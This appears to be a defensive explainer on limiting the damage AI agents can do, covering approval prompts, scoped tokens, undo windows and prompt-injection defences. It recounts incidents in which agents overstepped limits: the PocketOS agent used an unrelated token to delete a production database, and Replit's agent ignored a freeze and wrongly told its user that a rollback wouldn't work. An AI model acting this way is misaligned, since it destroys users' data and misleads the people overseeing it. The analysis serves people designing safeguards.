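A limit on single actions needs a limit on their total. Without the cap of five refunds a day, an agent could pay out 120 euros as six refunds of 20 euros without triggering a request for approval. ASU's default policy requires approval again after five changes or 200 dollars within ten minutes, whatever the size of each change.

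#### Making actions easier to undo

A company can also change the action so that it needs less protection. For example, an agent that writes to guests can save its messages as drafts for the front desk to send. Each draft is a proposal that staff can review without special software.

When an agent deletes a record, the system can mark it as deleted, hide it, and erase it only after a delay, perhaps 30 days. IBM recommends such recovery windows for destructive tools. The delay offers no protection if the agent can also erase records permanently, so someone else has to hold that permission.

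Some actions have a counterpart, called a compensating action, that repairs most of the damage. If a workflow reserves a room, charges a card and then fails to send the confirmation, the software can refund the card and release the room. Huang and Zhou recommend building an agent's longer plans from steps that each have a compensating action. But the compensating action can itself be hard to reverse. The company can rebook a released room only until someone else takes it, and charging a guest's card again after a mistaken refund may need the guest's consent. Refunds are therefore still good candidates for the agent to propose rather than execute directly, even though they look easy to reverse.

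### Planning modes

Many coding agents offer a planning mode, in which the agent reads files and writes a plan but changes nothing until the user accepts it. This mode may work quite differently from one product to another, even when the button is the same.

In one version, the harness adds a sentence to the prompt such as "Only plan for now, and don't make any changes." The model still has its credentials and the tools that make changes, so a call to `cancel_booking` would run.

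In the other version, the harness removes the writing tools or switches to a read-only credential. A call to `cancel_booking` would then fail, whatever the model's reason for making it. An engineer can tell the two versions apart by calling `cancel_booking` in planning mode and then checking the booking. The test should cover every way of making changes, since a shell left available for reading files can usually write them too.

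Even an enforced planning mode restricts the agent only while it plans. Once the user accepts a plan such as "Clean up the unpaid invoices", the harness typically restores the write tools, and the agent may then do things the plan didn't mention. The harness can't tie the user's approval to an exact action, because a plan in ordinary prose doesn't specify one to hash. The company can use the plan to agree on the general approach and still require a separate proposal for each refund that follows.

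### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

The plan-then-execute pattern has a similar name but solves a different problem. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a defence that needs no human approval. The model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and the harness then permits only those calls, in that order.

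In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two calls, first to read the calendar and then to send an email to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan was complete before the model read the entry.

The planted text can still change what the email says, since the content comes from the calendar. The pattern also doesn't protect against instructions in the request itself, which is a serious limit for the booking company's support agent, whose requests are emails from strangers. And an agent with a fixed list can't adapt to what it finds, such as a booking with two invoices.

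The pattern suits the billing agent better, because its requests come from logged-in managers. Suppose the manager of hotel 17 writes, "Refund what the attached letter asks for." The agent would plan to read the letter and then call `propose_refund` once. A forged letter couldn't make the agent email out the hotel's guest list. But it could still supply the invoice number and the amount, so the proposal would need the same rules and approval as any other.

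## What human approval catches and what it misses

The booking company's rules require a manager's approval for any refund over 20 euros. This protects the hotel only if the manager notices when something is wrong. Studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't, at least when products ask for approval in the usual way.

### How often people say yes

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they do object to some things. But people also reject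 plans because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

Showing people a command they should refuse is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue. People pay less attention to each question as they answer more of the same kind.

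The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so the study may understate how careful people are at work. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change that replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code doesn't reliably carry over to actions.

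Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more. Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's changes line by line, were more careful with four of the seven kinds of action. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

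### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 205 were GitHub bug reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The study excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. In total, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

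Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both problems.

These failures need different repairs. Clearer wording doesn't help a user who has switched the prompts off, unless it persuades them to switch the prompts back on. And `python3 setup.py` can still mislead a user who reads every prompt. It looks like a routine installation command, but it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

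The 105 reports are good evidence of how approval fails, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which agents did no damage or the prompts at which a user stopped a bad command. A user who loses a home directory also has far more reason to file a bug report than one who refuses a bad command. Without those counts, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about OpenAI's coding agent Codex don't show that either is more dangerous than a product with fewer users.

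### When every step is permitted

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor only the summary totals.

1. The agent reads the invoices, which the task requires.
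2. A supplier's note contains a planted instruction, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent has permission to write files.
3. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

The tool, recipient and file name in the last request all look right, but the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private. Binding the approval to the exact action doesn't help, because the agent would send exactly the file the user approved.

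Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that shows the combined consequence of several steps. A monitor outside the model records every call and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. The prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. It links to the recorded steps, and the person decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

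The study compared four prompts by assigning 20 unpaid volunteers to each. The 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, making 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well, in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
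| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Only the last two rows test whether the arrangement matters, and that result is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new arrangement, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each prompt.

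Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious. A hotel manager, who might see one bad refund in a thousand, would probably catch a smaller share of the bad ones. The table is therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for predicting how many harmful actions a company would stop.

The new prompt also depends on the monitor. In a separate test with 120 harmful cases, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7, and reported that it lacked evidence in 6. It raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When the monitor blocked actions without asking anyone, the number of harmful runs that ended in damage fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Software that can recognize a violation this well should usually block it instead of asking a person, who may approve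 it.

### When to ask, and what people can answer

Wang and colleagues compared 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. The products differ in when they ask:

| When the product asks | Example | What goes without review |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Claude Code's manual mode | nothing, but users get tired |
| Once for a plan | the coding agent Devin | the details of each step |
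| Once for a session | GitHub's Copilot CLI | later actions that nobody foresaw |
| When an action would leave the sandbox | Codex | harm inside the sandbox |

Asking for approval only when an action would reach outside the sandbox can greatly reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reports an 84% reduction for Claude Code, according to Wang and colleagues. This works well for an agent that edits copies of files, but less well for the booking company's billing agent, because almost everything important it does affects someone outside the sandbox.

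Session-wide permissions tend to grow because each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let users narrow these permissions later. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts turned off.

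Most products accept only yes or no, sometimes with an option to remember the answer. LangChain's toolkit also lets the person edit the action. Suppose the billing agent proposes a refund of 120 euros and the manager knows the guest is owed 100. With only yes or no, the manager has to refuse and wait for another proposal, or approve a 20-euro overpayment. Editing is quicker and gives the manager a reason to read the amount. The edited refund is a new action, so the software has to apply the rules again and compute a new fingerprint. The survey compares features and doesn't measure whether people who can edit catch more errors.

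Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing the same result either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, one person described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue with a different approach. The person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A refusal should therefore apply to the result the agent was trying to achieve, not just to one command. If the manager refuses a refund on invoice 88213, the harness can block further refund proposals for that invoice until the manager reopens it.

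#### Fewer prompts did not bring better answers

Users can also set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

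One group approved every action. Another group answered only the prompts that a model passed on, including those for all seven excessive actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
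| A model, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. The study doesn't establish why, but setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

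These results count against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful answers. But answering 18 prompts in a few minutes can't reproduce the fatigue of a working day, so the results don't show that 200 prompts are as safe as 10. Some participants may also have welcomed actions that the study counted as excessive, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. In the group asked to approve each action individually, 88% allowed that call.

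### When a model approves instead

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether an action may run. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without the classifier's approval. For other actions, the classifier makes a quick first judgment and reasons at more length only if that judgment is to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither can persuade it to allow an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

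Anthropic began making this mode the default in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic has published error rates from four tests:

| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | missed 17% |
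| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | missed 11% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

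On the testers' commands, the classifier did far better than people, who missed 86%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, and independent tests with vague requests give much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits aren't. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran these tasks on three products with automatic approval:

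| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checker had no access to these rules, so these rates mostly measure missing instructions. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help.

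A sentence stating the limits did reduce the share of forbidden actions approved, to between 8% and 26% depending on the product, and the share of permitted actions blocked, to 3% or less. When the agents repeated the tasks with this sentence in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, and a real user would have to think of the right limit beforehand.

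Wang and colleagues argue that agents will always need human participation, because only the user knows some of what they want. The experiment supports this, but it also suggests that people can contribute more by stating their limits once, before the work begins, than by answering prompts during it. The booking company's harness already sets one of these limits for its users by taking the hotel from its own records.

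### 200 prompts or five

Suppose an employee answers 200 approval prompts a day and one of them is for a harmful action. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Prompts a day | Time on each | Time a day | Chance of refusing the harmful one | Missed in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, answered quickly | 5 s | 17 min | 10% | 18 |
| 200, answered carefully | 30 s | 100 min | 50% | 10 |
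| 5, answered very carefully | 2 min | 10 min | 70% | 6 |

With five prompts, the employee spends the least time and misses the fewest harmful actions. But the last row assumes that the harmful action is always among the five, and software has to choose those five from 200. Let *r* be the chance that the software asks about the harmful action, and *d* the chance that the person then refuses it. If the software allows everything it doesn't ask about, the chance of stopping the harmful action is

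*r* × *d*.

If the software picks out 90% of harmful actions, the overall catch rate is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, still better than careful answers to 200 prompts. If it picks out only half, the rate is 35%, which is better than the hurried employee's but worse than the careful one's. To match the careful employee, the software has to pick out about 71% of harmful actions (0.5 / 0.7).

Even at 63%, the company would miss about seven harmful actions in 20 days, so it still needs to limit the damage one approved action can do.

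### Better prompts, fixed rules and a second reviewer

The company can start by improving the prompt itself. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* judged actions by whether they fitted the task, and the study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Combined with the idea of showing where an action came from, a refund prompt might read:

```
Refund 120.00 euros to the card that paid invoice 88213

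Guest           Ana Ruiz, hotel 17
Can be undone   rarely
Why we ask      the refund is over 20 euros
Agent had read  invoice 88213
                a letter attached to the guest's email
```

The harness can fill in the last two lines from its trace. They show the manager that the hotel's supposed agreement came from the guest, which is a good reason to phone the front desk. But the prompt can't show that the letter is forged or list anything the harness didn't record. If almost every refund is fine, managers may also stop reading the prompt.

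Fixed rules can settle routine cases without asking a person for approval. The booking company already allows small refunds and refuses any refund on another hotel's invoice. Such rules work best on specific operations. Zhong and colleagues link 52 of their reports to filters that check a command's text instead of its effect. A filter may block the delete command `rm` but miss a Python program that deletes the same file. Even good rules cover only what somebody foresaw, and a mistaken refund of 15 euros would go through unnoticed.

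For files, the company can also replace many prompts with one review at the end. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. YoloFS asks the user immediately before an agent reads a protected file, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. Users also can't take back an email or a payment at a final review, and they may skim a long list of changes just as they would skim prompts.

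Irreversible actions may justify a second reviewer. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues required extra human review for high-risk changes, but the survey didn't measure how many errors that review caught. If two reviewers each refused 70% of harmful actions and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. But two people who read the same prompt are likely to miss some of the same things, and each may rely on the other to check.

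A second reviewer is more useful if they check a different source of information from the first. For a large refund, the manager could read the prompt while the front desk checks the hotel's records and finds no agreement matching the forged letter. The guest would have to wait for both answers, so the company would reserve this for large refunds and for emails to every guest of a hotel. Smaller refunds would still depend on one person or a rule. Neither reviewer would catch the error if the hotel's records were wrong.

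## How the four mistakes combine to widen the damage

Some bad actions will get past the rules and the reviewers. The damage then depends on how much the agent can reach and how long it continues before somebody stops it.

### Counting the support agent's reach

The shared key grants 2,400 permissions, one for each pair of operation and hotel. How many of those pairs the support agent can reach depends on its tools as well as its credential:

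| Tools | Credential for the support agent | Pairs within reach |
|---|---|---|
| `call_api` | shared key | 12 × 200 = 2,400 |
| four narrow tools, and the model chooses the hotel | shared key | 4 × 200 = 800 |
| four narrow tools | token for those operations at one hotel | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| four narrow tools, and another tool that can read the shared key | token for those operations at one hotel | 12 × 200 = 2,400 |

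Most of the reduction comes from the token. With this token, even `call_api` would give the agent only 4 pairs, because the booking system would reject all other requests. But many services can't issue such precise tokens. If the booking system could limit a token only by hotel, `call_api` would leave the agent with 12 pairs, including deleting that hotel's records. The narrow tools would remove 8 of them.

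The last row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the company gives the support agent new tokens, but the reporting agent still uses the shared key, and the support agent's shell can open a file containing a copy of that key. The new tokens protect nothing until the company revokes the old key or moves it where the support agent can't read it.

The number of pairs doesn't measure how much harm an agent could do. Changing the bank account that receives one hotel's money could do more harm than reading occupancy at all 200 hotels. A pair can also cover many records, so an agent with only 4 pairs could cancel every booking at one hotel.

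### How long it goes on

If an injected instruction makes the support agent cancel bookings at two calls a second, and nobody notices for ten minutes, the agent can make 2 × 600 = 1,200 calls. A limit of five cancellations a minute would reduce that to 50.

Hidden tool calls lengthen the time before anyone notices an error. If a guest reads only "Updated 2 bookings" and the log has no entry, the error may go unnoticed until a family arrives at the front desk the next morning.

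An undo period helps if someone notices before it ends. The company could hold each cancelled room for an hour before offering it to anyone else. If the agent makes *v* cancellations an hour, somebody stops it after *D* hours, and staff can undo a cancellation for *U* hours, the number that staff can no longer undo is

*v* × (*D* − *U*),

or zero if *U* is longer than *D*. The results for the booking company, assuming there are enough bookings to cancel, are:

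| Protection | Lost if noticed after 10 minutes | Lost if noticed after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 72,000 |
| Five a minute | 50 | 3,000 |
| Five a minute, and one hour to undo | 0 | 2,700 |
| Every cancellation waits for approval | 0, unless someone approves | 0, unless someone approves |

The undo period saves everything in the first column but little in the second, so it helps much less if the calls are hidden. It also restores only the booking, and a guest who has received a cancellation email may already have paid for a room elsewhere.

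With a proposal step, the agent queues cancellations for approval instead of making them. Fifty proposals for one hotel within ten minutes would also be a clear warning, although a tired manager might approve some of them. Guests with ordinary requests have to wait, however, so the company might require approval only after an agent's first few cancellations at a hotel.

Reach also caps these numbers. If the agent has a token for one hotel with 300 future bookings, it will run out of bookings to cancel after two and a half minutes without a rate limit, or after an hour with one. The rate limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. If the company runs 20 copies and allows each one five cancellations a minute, the real limit is 100 a minute.

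A rate limit can't help when one call does all the harm. Deleting a hotel's records takes a single request, and so did the deletion at PocketOS.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its database ran on Railway, the hosting company that lost its customers' keys to an intruder six months later. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production data on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written from Railway's side, confirms the main steps.

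1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage space that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services.
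4. The token covered the whole account. Railway's *Public API* describes this as the broadest scope, which permits any action the account's owner may take.
5. The agent used `curl`, a common command for sending web requests, to send Railway's API the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
6. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

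The volume held the production database, with the live data of PocketOS's customers. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway had warned of this in a list of caveats in its documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping these companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS's newest customers had disappeared from the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

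Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, as many reports do. The figure comes from Crane's post, written 30 hours after the deletion. By then, customers were already working again with the old data. Railway recovered the missing data after about two days.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane had notified Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the two days passed before the restoration began.

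Railway hasn't said exactly which copy it used. It keeps "disaster backups" at another location in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests some may have survived.

#### The agent's explanation

Crane and Railway agree on the token, the API call, the immediate deletion and the recovery. Only Crane gives details of the staging task and the file that held the token.

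The agent's reasons are much less certain. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". The model wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the deletion and in reply to a question that already assumed a failure. Live Science points out that agents can write what appeases the user, and Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies so heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

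The guess about staging is plausible because it would explain why an agent working on a test copy deleted a live database. The rule that the agent quoted in its explanation fits less well. It forbids destructive commands in git, a program that stores versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the agent broke the rule's purpose but not its wording. Crane published the command and the explanation, but no trace showing what the agent had read about the volume beforehand.

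Later retellings have introduced errors. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud, but Crane and Abdelwahab both identify it as a Railway token. The difference matters for the repair because AWS customers can limit a key to particular operations, and Crane complains that PocketOS couldn't do this at Railway.

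### Who was to blame

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He argues that PocketOS followed the industry's recommendations by using a leading model, writing explicit safety rules and choosing a popular editor whose maker advertises protection against destructive commands. Railway's API then accepted a token that PocketOS had created for web addresses and deleted live data without requiring confirmation.

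Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions. Computing reported that many people on X blamed PocketOS itself for trusting an agent with critical work.

Crane overstates the case when he writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it permits everything. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway's page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced too broad a token. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because its limits apply to where it works, not to which operations it permits. If the web addresses belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment could probably have deleted the production volume too.

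Crane's demand for a confirmation step is also hard to meet, because scripts use an API with nobody present to type "DELETE". Abdelwahab writes that customers' automated release systems relied on commands running as soon as they arrived. But Railway already kept data for 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, a safeguard that needs nobody present. It hadn't applied this delay to the API.

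Railway's staff knew about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer trying to repair a database with two volumes deleted the wrong one through the same API call. The customer asked on Railway's forum whether any copy survived (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API bypassed the 48-hour window, but didn't mention disaster backups. PocketOS may therefore have recovered its data partly because Crane's post drew millions of views.

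PocketOS also made avoidable mistakes by leaving a powerful token in an ordinary file and keeping no recent copy of its data outside the volume. Crane replies that the company would never have stored the token if Railway had explained what the token permitted. That is a fair answer about the token but not about the backups, since Railway's documentation did include the warning.

The responsibility of Cursor and Anthropic is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from either company. The model clearly chose badly when it met an obstacle and turned to a more powerful method, as models often did in the ToolPrivBench tests. But Crane doesn't mention in the post whether anyone had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking, so Cursor's protection may have failed or somebody may have switched it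 off.

### What Railway changed

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would now stay recoverable for 48 hours, like those deleted through the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups and will reconsider how its website presents the different tokens.

He recommends that agents connect through Railway's own MCP server. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, the tokens are short-lived, and the server offers only a fixed set of tools. He overstates the protection when he concludes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" there, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. An agent that also has a shell can find an old token on the machine and bypass the MCP server, much as PocketOS's agent did.

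The delay is the more dependable change because it works however the agent reaches the API. Railway also emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, so a person learns of the deletion even if the agent doesn't report it. If the delay had been in place in April, Crane, who knew on Friday that the volume was missing, would have had until Sunday afternoon to restore it.

The 48-hour window doesn't cover every way of losing data. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a forum post from May, describes a Railway customer replacing a production volume by accident. The reply explained that the window applies to a deleted volume, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it instead. Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends exporting copies of the database to separate storage,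 which can be outside Railway. To protect those copies from an agent, the credential for that storage also has to be kept where the agent can't read it.

The delay has confused some customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume, receiving a success message and still finding the volume in the list. Thinking the command had failed, the user tried again several times by different methods, and later suggested that the message report the volume as queued for deletion and kept for 48 hours. Clear wording matters for agents too, because an agent could make the same mistake and move on to a more drastic command.

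Customers also can't shorten the delay. When alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, asked Railway to remove a volume immediately, the automated reply was that staff couldn't speed it up. This is inconvenient for someone who needs to erase data quickly, but it also means that an agent can't get the delay waived by asking.

### Which repair would have saved the data

At least two of the four mistakes were clearly present at PocketOS, and a third was present in part:

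| Mistake | Present at PocketOS? | Would its repair have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| All-purpose tool | Yes. The agent could run `curl` and send any web request | Yes, if a sandbox had blocked the file with the token or Railway's API |
| Shared static API key | In part. The token was long-lived and very broad, but neither account mentions several agents sharing it | Yes, if the token had worked only in staging |
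| Hidden tool calls | No sign of any before the deletion | No. One call did all the damage |
| No line between proposing and executing | Yes | Yes, if a person had seen what the call would delete and refused |

Narrow Railway tools would not have been enough, because the agent could still have used the shell to send its own request. Giving each agent its own key would not have helped either if the key had covered the whole account. An expiry time on the token would probably have worked, since PocketOS had created it for an earlier job.

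Better logging could only have helped afterwards. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, but by then it was complete. The call also had effects that its text didn't show. It identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention live data or backups.

That would also have weakened an ordinary approval prompt. A developer who saw only a `curl` command and an identifier might have approved it, especially after a day of harmless prompts. The prompt would have needed to read something like "Delete the production database and all its backups". Railway could produce that description from its own records, but Cursor had only the command.

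Delayed deletion didn't require anyone to make a good decision beforehand. In the formula above, *D* was about ten minutes, the time Crane took to notice, and *U* was zero when the agent called the API. With a *U* of 48 hours, PocketOS would have had a short outage and lost no data, even with the same agent, shell and token.

### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database without needing to find anyone's token. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ran destructive commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

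Replit's applications used a single database for both testing and live customer data, according to SaaStr, so an agent with permission to experiment also had permission to delete real records. The freeze did not change which commands the database accepted, so the agent could still delete those records with its normal access.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns data to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that Replit could restore. Like the PocketOS agent, this one also wrote a dramatic apology. It claimed to have panicked, but the apology is equally weak evidence of why it acted.

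Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The Stack quotes him as saying Replit had backups and a one-click restore, so better information about recovery would have spared Lemkin some trouble. Replit's main fix was to give each application separate development and production databases. It also announced a planning mode and improvements to its rollback system.

Replit now states that its agent can't modify the production database, but the agent's changes can still reach it indirectly. When a user publishes an application, Replit updates the production database with any changes the agent made to the development database's structure, including deleted columns and tables. Publishing is now the step that executes the agent's proposed changes, so the user needs to check them first.

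### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes by itself, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire and The Decoder summarize the Financial Times account.

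In a published rebuttal, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions in its cloud), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon says the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS.

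The two accounts of the December outage are compatible on the main point. Amazon explains why the change was possible, and the newspaper's sources describe which change the agent chose. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as antjanlaban's mistake at Railway shows. The agent still matters, because a company that lets software choose and carry out changes without review depends more on having the right permissions in place.

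Amazon has since begun requiring peer review for access to production systems, which could catch an overly broad role before an agent uses it. But if the review covers only access, an agent that needs permission to delete environments for its normal work could still delete the wrong one.
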